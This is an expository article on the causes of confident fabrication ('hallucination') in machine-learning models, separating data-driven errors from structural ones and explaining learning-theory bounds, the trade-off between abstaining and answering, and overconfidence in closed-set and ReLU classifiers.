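# Confident fabrication caused by wrong problem framing or unsuitable model structure in machine learning

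## What fabrication is and where its causes can lie

Machine-learning systems sometimes produce plausible but false output without any sign of doubt. This happens in chatbots, translation and speech-recognition software, and programs that sharpen or generate pictures. Most papers call such output hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer name because the software perceives nothing. Some fabrication is caused by bad training data. It can also occur when every training example is correct, either because of how people set up the task or because the model cannot express the right answer. Anyone repairing a system needs to know the cause, because cleaning the data helps only when the data are bad.

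Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Three explanations are possible. First, although the prompt allowed a refusal, training may have discouraged one: if a lucky guess earned some credit and a blank earned none, training would favour giving a date. Second, the model may have been unable to represent the answer, much as an eight-digit calculator cannot represent one third exactly. Third, the training text may have given a wrong date or none.

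The second explanation looks weak here. Kalai and colleagues point out that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, so their structure can hold a fact of this kind. A wrong date in the training text also fits poorly, since one would expect the model to repeat that date rather than give three different ones. That leaves a gap in the data combined with some pressure to answer. The model could not learn the right date because of the gap, and the pressure led it to give a wrong date anyway.

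### Kinds of fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the input and is presented without any sign of doubt. Research on summarising and translating text usually divides fabrications into two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In one of the survey's examples, a news text reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary that dates the approval to 2021 is intrinsic. In another, a summary of a text about the slow progress of a COVID-19 vaccine adds that China has already begun clinical trials, which is extrinsic because the text does not mention China. Extrinsic output may still be true, and in open conversation an added fact can be welcome.

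The division assumes that there is a source, but a chatbot often has only a question, so the meanings of the terms have shifted. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world, and the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) likewise measures extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, instead uses "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the user's input and consistency within the output. Under this scheme, a model that correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3 fails on faithfulness because its steps conflict.

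The older meanings are more useful for finding a cause because they refer to the input, which one can inspect. The three birthdays are extrinsic because nothing in the question settles the date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. That error is intrinsic because the word, with its single D, was in the prompt.

In work on images, "hallucination" was at first a term of praise. Ji and colleagues trace it to Baker and Kanade's work on super-resolution, which enlarges a picture and fills in detail. The detail was invented on purpose, and it counts as a fabrication only if the user takes it for a record of what the camera saw.

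### Two senses of "confident"

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as the statement of incorrect "facts" with high confidence. High confidence can mean that the model gave the output a high probability, or merely that the wording is assertive. The wording can be assertive even when the probability is not high. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The Bank of Canada is expected to" with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". If the model outputs "raise", the reader sees a flat statement that rates will rise, with no sign of the 0.4 probability given to the alternatives. Similarly, if a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, this suggests that no single date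 had most of the probability, even though the model stated each one without qualification.

Pesaranghader and Li warn of the opposite case, in which the probability is sharply peaked on a wrong answer, so the model returns the same falsehood every time. Asking repeatedly exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it misses these. Asking a model how sure it is is not a reliable test either, because the reply ("0.65", say) is more generated text and need not match the probabilities inside the model. Those probabilities are also for words rather than claims, and one claim can be worded in many ways.

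### How such a model works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The architecture is the formula's fixed layout, and the model family is everything that layout can express as the parameters vary. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the objective, which is a penalty averaged over examples.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word). In pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Truth affects the penalty only to the extent that true continuations are common in the text. Post-training then adjusts the model with sample answers and human ratings. To generate text, the software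 picks a word by some rule (decoding), appends it and repeats.

A function called softmax computes the probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each option's raw score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one, so the listed options receive all of the probability, even if they all fit badly.

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims are true, so about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. A calibrated system can still fabricate. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it is forced to print will be wrong 364 times in 365.

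### Four sources of error

Kalai and colleagues illustrate a poor model with a straight line used to separate the inside of a circle from the outside. With numbers added, the same example can be used to distinguish four sources of error that look the same in the output.

A simple example is a model that classifies positions in a square two units wide. Positions inside a central circle, which covers half the square's area, are valid, and the rest are invalid. The model can only draw one straight line and call everything on one side valid and everything on the other invalid. The best line runs parallel to an edge and cuts off a strip about 0.38 units wide as invalid, but it still misclassifies about 37% of the square, mostly positions outside the circle that it calls valid. More examples would not help, because this is approximation error, the error that remains for the best member of the model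 family however much data there is. Kalai and colleagues write opt(G) for the lowest error rate that any member of a family G can reach, which is about 0.37 here.

If we fit the line to twenty labelled examples instead of the whole square, the best line for those examples will usually differ from the best line for the square, and it might misjudge 42% of the square. The additional five percentage points are estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. If training stops before it finds the best line for the twenty examples, and the resulting line misjudges 44% of the square, the last two points are optimisation error, which longer or better training removes.

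The fourth source is irreducible uncertainty. Suppose that for one example in ten a coin toss decides the label, and that the toss leaves no trace in the example's position. Even a model that draws the circle perfectly then errs on 5% of examples, and no model that receives only positions can do better. In general:

total error = irreducible uncertainty + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

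Without the coin tosses, the total in the example is 44% = 0 + 37 + 5 + 2. Kalai and colleagues divide poor models more coarsely, into two groups. In the first, the model family cannot represent the concept. In the second, the family can represent it, but the trained model fits badly. The first group corresponds to approximation error, and the second covers much of the other two types of model error.

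An error of this sort need not be confident. Suppose the straight-line model gives probabilities instead of verdicts, rising smoothly from one side of the line to the other, and is trained with the logarithmic penalty. Because the layout is symmetrical, its best option is to give 50% everywhere. This doesn't help separate valid points from invalid ones, but it is calibrated because half the square is valid. If the task requires a verdict, the model again labels some invalid points "valid" without qualification. The model family therefore causes the error in this toy case, and the framing of the task makes it confident.

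### How surveys sort the causes

Surveys mostly sort the causes of fabrication by the stage of model development at which they enter, but the number of stages varies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses six, while *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses three.

| Survey | Main groups of causes | Detail of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Data; training and inference | Exposure bias sits under training and inference |
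| Huang and colleagues | Data; training; inference | Repair methods follow the same groups |
| Alansari and Luqman | Data; architecture; pretraining; fine-tuning; evaluation; inference | The objective sits under architecture, softmax under inference |
| Lamba and colleagues | Data; training; inference | Architecture sits under training |
| Pesaranghader and Li | Model; data; context | Objective and decoding both sit under model |

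(Inference is the stage at which the finished model produces output.)

These schemes classify missing facts differently. Alansari and Luqman put outdated and rarely mentioned facts under data, and Pesaranghader and Li do the same with gaps in knowledge. Lamba and colleagues put questions that go beyond the training data under inference, using the example of a model that gives a specific figure for the population of Atlantis. The example is awkward because Atlantis has no population, so no additional data could supply the number, and the only right response is to decline or to correct the question.

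Exposure bias is harder to classify. In training, a language model predicts each word from correct preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own words, and one early mistake can put it in a situation that training never covered. Ji and colleagues classify this problem under training and inference, while Alansari and Luqman classify it under pretraining. An engineer can't tell from either label whether better data would help. Better data would not be enough by itself, because the mismatch exists as long as the preceding words in training are always correct.

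The surveys also differ over decoding. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that more random word choice goes with more hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman consider it safer to always choose a high-probability word. Lamba and colleagues list that practice among the causes of hallucination. These views can both be right, since random choice will sometimes pick an unlikely false word, while always choosing a likely word can pick a false one that the model then builds the rest of the text on.

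Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a kind of post-training that rewards answers human raters prefer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on fabrication as still under debate. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions, while Pesaranghader and Li warn that raters may reward a fluent and confident style at the expense of accuracy. Both probably happen, to different kinds of statement.

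Pesaranghader and Li say that their scheme is not meant to attribute each error to a single root cause. That is sensible for day-to-day monitoring, but it leaves diagnosis incomplete, because someone can know the stage at which a cause enters without knowing what would remove it.

### The test of error-free data

A cause of fabrication is structural if it would remain after someone corrected every false statement and wrong label in the training data and retrained the same system on the same task. Such a cause lies in the model family or the problem framing. The framing is the set of choices that define the task: what counts as an input, which outputs the system may give, what training optimises and how people score the results. An error is data-driven if it comes from data that are false, noisy, unrepresentative or missing the needed fact.

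Kalai and colleagues assume a training distribution that gives errors a probability of zero and show that pretraining can still be expected to produce a model that makes them. Learning theory also gives lower bounds on how often this happens. Ji and colleagues cite older practical evidence from Parikh and colleagues, in which systems still hallucinated although the training outputs hardly departed from their sources. Those outputs were not perfectly faithful, so the evidence supports a structural cause without proving it. Nobody can remove every error from a web-sized collection of text, so researchers approximate the test of training on error-free data with experiments that vary the data and the model separately.

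When each training output is paired with an input, the meaning of "error-free" depends on the task. WIKIBIO, a dataset for generating short biographies, pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia article with the article's first sentence. According to a count that Ji and colleagues cite, 62% of those sentences contain information that the box lacks. The sentences may all be true, but a model trained on these pairs still learns to add details that its input does not support. For this task, an example is therefore error-free only if its output follows from its input. In open-ended dialogue, a good reply often adds something new, so removing such additions from the training data would change the task.

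A fact missing from otherwise correct data is a borderline case, because the test does not cover gaps. Kalai and Vempala's formal framework, as *Innovation* (2026) describes it, avoids this difficulty by defining a fact as any statement that can occur in the collection of documents from which the training text comes. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The definition is convenient for proofs, but it counts a true birthday that Wikipedia omits as a hallucination and does not count a false one that Wikipedia contains.

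For diagnosis, it is better to split a case like the three birthdays into two errors. The missing date is a data-driven error, since without it the model could be right only by luck. Guessing a date anyway is a structural error, because correct data with the same gap would not prevent it. Another document giving Kalai's birthday might fix this fabrication, but it would not help with the next person missing from the training text. A system that could answer "I don't know" without penalty would handle both cases, though it still would not know either date.

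## What learning theory says about errors from the model and from missing data

Kalai and colleagues use learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from examples, to work out how often a model must guess wrongly when its data lack the answer. They compare two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. A program that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging them. Researchers have studied judging tasks for decades, and this comparison lets them apply the known limits on judging to text generation.

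### Turning a language model into a judge

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into |V| valid statements, which form the set V, and |E| errors, which form the set E. The training text follows a probability distribution p and contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. Pretraining produces a model that gives each statement x a probability q(x), written p̂(x) in the paper. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to the statements in E.

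They call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements that occur as often as they do in real text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E. A threshold turns the language model into a judge: it labels a statement valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. The share of test items with the wrong label is err_iiv. The main result holds for any model:

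err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. If A is the set of statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives those statements and their share of real text.

The earlier model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model labels every date invalid. These labels are right for all the errors in the test and wrong for all the valid items, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so A is empty and δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

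The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so these mistakes count at least twice as much in err as in err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the judge rejects. If B is the set of all statements below the threshold, the rejected valid statements have a total probability of p(B) in real text, and the model gives B the same probability to within δ. B contains at most |V| valid statements, and the model gives each a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so valid statements receive only a little of B's probability and errors must receive the rest.

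Kalai and colleagues also extend the result to models that answer prompts. The threshold then depends on the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. If "I don't know" counts as valid, each birthday question has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364.

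### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would be of little use if δ were usually large, but pretraining tends to keep it small because any gap between q(A) and p(A) means that a simple adjustment would reduce the average logarithmic penalty. The adjustment multiplies the model's probabilities for the statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose those statements make up 60% of real text but the model gives them 70%, so δ is 0.1. At s = 1, the penalty changes with s at a rate of q(A) − p(A), or 0.1, so lowering s to 0.9 reduces the penalty by about 0.009. If the model family is flexible enough to make this adjustment, no such improvement remains once training has reached a minimum.

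A small δ is a weak requirement, since even the uninformed birthday model meets it. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts support the general idea, but they don't measure δ, because choosing among four listed answers is a different task from composing a statement.

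The theorem allows for models that never err, such as one that always outputs "I don't know". If real text always gives the date, this model puts all of its probability on a response that never appears in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on errors falls slightly below zero. A model that copies out random training documents also makes no errors if the documents are correct. It gives no probability to true statements outside its data, and its δ is roughly the share of real text that those statements make up. Both models avoid fabrication by predicting text badly, which pretraining penalises.

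### Missing data: facts that appear once

A model can learn a spelling rule and apply it to new words, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary. In their formal version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training text contains either that answer or "I don't know".

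If a person is absent from the data, training cannot have taken their birthday into account, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. However the judge has labeled the possible dates, its expected error rate for this person is one half. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the probability that a new document states the birthday of someone absent from the data.

Nobody can count the people missing from the data directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that a new document will be about one of them. Suppose ten documents give birthdays: four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and Chen, Dora and Emil have one each. Three of the ten documents contain a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.3, and the estimate is that 30% of further documents will be about someone new. The rate in the theorem is calculated by dividing by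 the number of documents, not the number of people, which would give 0.6.

With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c, the bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The model must therefore err at a rate of at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, which is about 0.18.

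Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. Their algorithm memorises every answer in the data. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most 0.201, so the singleton rate closely predicts it. But the lower bound is informative only with a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the bound is negative.

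The architecture does not appear in the formula, so a larger or better-designed network cannot beat the bound while δ stays at zero. More data help if they repeat facts that had appeared only once, but the singleton rate may hardly fall if they mostly add new one-off facts. Examples of "I don't know" in the training text are also a limited remedy, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions occur in that text.

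Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It covers models that generate text without a prompt and does not account for "I don't know" responses. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The 2025 proof replaces the separate argument for arbitrary facts with the general comparison between writing and judging.

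Kalai and Vempala distinguish fabrications that the bound can explain from those it cannot. They consider posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Authors and indexes usually list a published article many times, so missing data give no statistical reason to fabricate a reference. The cause may be something else, such as a model too small to store all the titles. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, or for summaries that contradict the text the user supplied. A program that can check a summary against that text can filter out the mistakes.

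### An unsuitable model: the trigram example

To cover a model family that cannot represent the answer, Kalai and colleagues apply the same comparison to every model in the family. Each setting of the parameters, combined with each possible threshold, gives one judge. G is now the set of all these judges, and opt(G) is again the lowest error rate in the family, this time on Is-It-Valid. The bound becomes:

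err ≥ 2·opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here V_c and E_c are the valid and wrong responses to prompt c. The formula is useful when wrong responses greatly outnumber valid ones, as they do with dates. If there are as many valid responses as wrong ones, the middle term is 1 and the bound is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove another version for questions with exactly one correct response out of C choices and no "I don't know" option. It does not need δ at all:

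err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

Their example is a trigram model, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete two prompts that occur equally often: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". "Her" is correct after "She", and "his" after "He". The model receives only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt.

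If this probability is h, the model errs with probability 1 − h after "She" and h after "He". Its average error rate is (1 − h + h)/2 = 1/2, whatever value of h training produces. A judge based on this model gives each completion the same label after both prompts, so it is right after one prompt and wrong after the other, and opt(G) is 1/2. With C = 2, the theorem's bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, which equals the model's average error rate.

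A billion more correct sentences would not change this result. The remedy is a model that receives more of the prompt, which in this example means the previous eight words, enough to include "She" or "He". But a table of word counts is impractical at that length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word contexts and 10^32 possible eight-word contexts. Approximation error falls, but estimation error rises unless the amount of data grows enormously. Neural language models avoid the huge table by sharing parameters between similar contexts. Even so, Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these models' mistakes, such as miscounted letters, to an unsuitable model.

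The two bounds suggest different fixes. If a system fabricates facts that appear once or never in its training data, the singleton-rate bound applies and a new architecture will not help much. If the system fails on cases that its data cover thoroughly, the error may come from the model family, and more data of the same kind will not help. A large model can have both problems on different questions.

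### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly that no language model can avoid fabrication. They use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They assume that a function f gives the single correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

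Suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so each model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues do the same with an infinite list of every training stage of every model in some set that a program can enumerate. All models that run in polynomial time belong to such a set, and they argue that all current language models do too. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they define the correct output for question i as a string that differs from each of the first i models' outputs. They also prove that for any single computable model there is a computable f on which it fails.

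The proof does not depend on the architecture, the training method or the prompt. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends it to models that give probabilities and to questions with several correct answers. For each model, the extended proof defines the correct answers to one question so that they exclude the model's most probable output.

The argument's weak point is that it constructs the truth, f, to contradict the models, without giving any reason to think that birthdays, court cases or drug doses follow such a function. The f that defeats a given model is also computable, so another program can reproduce it without errors. The theorem therefore shows that no single model is right in every possible world, but leaves open whether a model could be right in ours.

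Xu and colleagues identify some concrete tasks that are too hard for models that run in polynomial time. One is listing every string of length n over two characters. There are over a trillion such strings when n = 40, and their number grows too fast for any polynomial-time model to list them all. Kalai and colleagues derive an error rate for a related example, in which a user asks a model to decrypt a message without the key. Suppose there are a million possible messages and no efficient algorithm can tell true decryptions from false ones with an error rate below 49.5%. An efficient model with δ = 0 must then give a wrong decryption about 99% of the time, even though "I don't know" would be a valid response. These errors come from the amount of computation the task requires, so neither more data of the same kind nor a different efficient model would remove them.

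### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal results and concludes from the infinite number of failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this does not follow. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from question 21 onwards fails on infinitely many inputs, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

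Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They strengthen the diagonal result by showing that a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model fail infinitely often. But they also prove that a training method exists that can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, whatever the acceptable answers are. The theorem requires enough training examples, with questions drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions and an acceptable answer to each.

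The proof uses a deliberately crude training method that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and with enough data, nearly all the short questions users are likely to ask will have appeared in the training set.

The amount of training data needed can be impossibly large. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are more than 4 × 10^28 possible inputs of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works, and they do not recommend the memoriser for practical use. Their result responds to a claim about what is possible in principle. If a deployed system fabricates often enough to be a nuisance, the diagonal argument does not explain it, and the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

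This fits the singleton-rate bound better than the titles of the two papers suggest. The memoriser fails on questions missing from its data, and the singleton rate estimates how common such questions are. For a fixed distribution, that rate approaches zero as the data grow, but possibly very slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the items appear exactly once even as the collection grows.

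### Validity against breadth

Other theorems concern models that must produce new valid statements without knowing the rule that makes them valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies an algorithm that receives examples from an unknown "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings. The algorithm knows only that the language is on a possibly infinite list of candidates. It is consistent if, with enough data, it produces only valid strings that it has not yet received. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every such string.

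According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that consistency alone is possible for every countable list of candidates, but their algorithm lost breadth as it became consistent. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for most lists, a large class of generators that includes next-word predictors cannot be both consistent and broad, so a broad generator in this class must keep producing some invalid strings.

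For example, suppose the strings are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are valid or all but one. An algorithm could output only numbers higher than any in its data. Eventually the data will contain a number above the invalid one, and every later output will be valid. But this algorithm never produces the lower numbers that are still missing from its data. To include them, it would have to determine whether a missing number is invalid or has not come up yet. However many examples it has received, infinitely many numbers are still missing, and the invalid one may be among them.

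Labelled examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle, because the invalid number eventually appears with its label. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are then compatible for every countable list. They suggest that post-training feedback can supply such examples, since it marks some outputs as bad. That seems reasonable, but the theorem assumes correct labels and unlimited data, while human raters make mistakes and can label only a limited number of outputs.

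Both properties are also all-or-nothing, but practical systems can accept a few errors or omissions. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the intermediate cases, in which an algorithm may err at a certain rate and need only produce a certain share of the valid strings. For every combination of error rate and breadth, some list of candidates allows that combination but nothing stricter, so no single limit on accuracy and coverage holds in general. The paper leaves open when a higher error rate allows an algorithm to cover more.

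### The price of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A program with a database and a calculator would never fabricate if it answered a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, and only if δ is small.

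Xu and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. Their theorem applies once a model answers a question outside its training data, and shows only that the answer would be wrong in some possible world. They also exclude systems that get information about the truth from a source other than their training examples, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The program with the database and the calculator is such a system, so the two papers do not contradict each other on this point.

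A program that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how many yes-or-no questions a program can be guaranteed to answer correctly while abstaining on the rest. His main example is a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, in which some sentences have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither.

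No program that always finishes can output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every disprovable one, even if any output, including an abstention, is allowed for the others. A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, but if neither exists the search never ends, and no general test can determine when to stop and abstain. Any program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer.

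Simpler theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, don't have this obstacle. An algorithm can answer every question in Presburger arithmetic, but it can take impractically long, so Xu and colleagues still list the theory among the tasks that are too hard for current models. Imamura's theorem is also about the worst case and, as he points out, doesn't estimate how often real systems fabricate. It does not justify giving a wrong answer when a program could abstain.

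### Which results depend on the architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer computes each next word from weighted relations among the preceding ones. They argue that this forces it to continue the text fluently whether or not the continuation is true, and that it "has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that human understanding is grounded in time and practical concerns, and that the model lacks this grounding. One example is a prompt asking how Galileo influenced Aristotle, who lived many centuries earlier.

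This argument is philosophical, not a theorem, and its central step is doubtful. A transformer must produce a next word, but its output can be "I don't know" or "Aristotle lived before Galileo". Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as a series of next-word probabilities. Generating one word at a time therefore adds no statistical reason to fabricate, though limited computation may still cause errors. Ackermann and Emanuilov observe that a model that accepts the false premise about Galileo often gives the right dates when asked for them directly, so the failure lies in how the model uses information it already has. They also blame fine-tuning that rewards complete answers over refusals. That cause is more plausible, but it is part of training, not the architecture.

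Among the theorems, the architecture matters most to the bound in opt(G), since a different model family has a different value of opt(G). The others apply much more widely:

| Result | What it applies to | What avoids the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton-rate bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Any architecture and training algorithm, for facts without a pattern and a small δ | Data that repeat the facts, or more abstention than in the training text |
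| Bound in opt(G) (Kalai and colleagues) | One model family at a time | A family that can represent the answer |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | Any computable model, with a truth constructed against it | Abstention, or information from outside the training examples |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | A large class of generators, including next-word predictors | Narrower output, or labelled invalid examples |
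| Limit on coverage (Imamura) | Any program that always finishes, on sufficiently hard yes-or-no questions | Abstention on some questions that have an answer |

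## Checking whether the system is able to give no answer

Abstaining avoids the errors in most of the results above, but many systems cannot abstain. They must choose from a fixed list of outputs with no entry for "none of these" or "I don't know", so they give a wrong answer to any input that has no right answer on the list. This fault in the problem framing is the easiest structural cause to find, sometimes just by reading the list, so it makes sense to check for it first.

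### The closed-set assumption

An image classifier with a softmax output normally rests on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the training classes. Suppose someone gives a photograph of a bicycle to a classifier whose classes are cat, dog and horse. If its raw scores, called logits, are 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 2.72/(2.72 + 1 + 0.37), or 0.67, "dog" 0.24 and "horse" 0.09.

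Logits of −99, −100 and −101 would give the same three probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A classifier can therefore score every class very low and still give "cat" a probability of 0.67. Multiplying the original logits by ten, to 10, 0 and −10, raises the probability of "cat" to 0.99995, although the photograph still shows a bicycle. The probability measures how far "cat" is ahead of the other listed classes, not whether the object belongs to any of them.

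Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give examples from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labels a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish from an unlisted class "hammerhead shark". Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown objects get a low probability for every class.

Newer vision-language models compare a picture with a list of written labels. The user can supply any labels, but the list is still finite. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models frequently give a listed label to an object that is not on the list. Simply adding more labels made the models worse both at their original task and at recognising unknown objects.

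### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move far enough away from its training data. The network consists of linear layers and ReLUs, which are units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

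The theorem takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. For any ε > 0, however small, there is an α and a class k such that:

probability of class k at αx ≥ 1 − ε

The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes within a region, and that the inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues expect practically any normally trained network to meet the first condition.

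The proof uses the points αx, which lie on a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the class with the highest rate eventually leads by an ever larger margin. For example, suppose the logits in the last region are 0.2α + 1 for "cat" and 0.1α + 3 for "dog". At α = 10 they are 3 and 4, and "cat" has a probability of 0.27. At α = 100 they are 21 and 13, and its probability is 0.9997. The theorem is limited to "almost any" input because two classes may tie for the highest rate in a few exceptional directions.

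A common way to make a classifier less confident is to divide all its logits by a constant, called the temperature. This only moves the overconfidence to larger values of α. With a temperature of 10, "cat" still has a probability of 0.9999 at α = 1,000. The model family causes the problem, and other families do not have it. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the input's distance to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

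The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, or to language models, whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still gave about 99% or more of these meaningless images a confidence above 95%.

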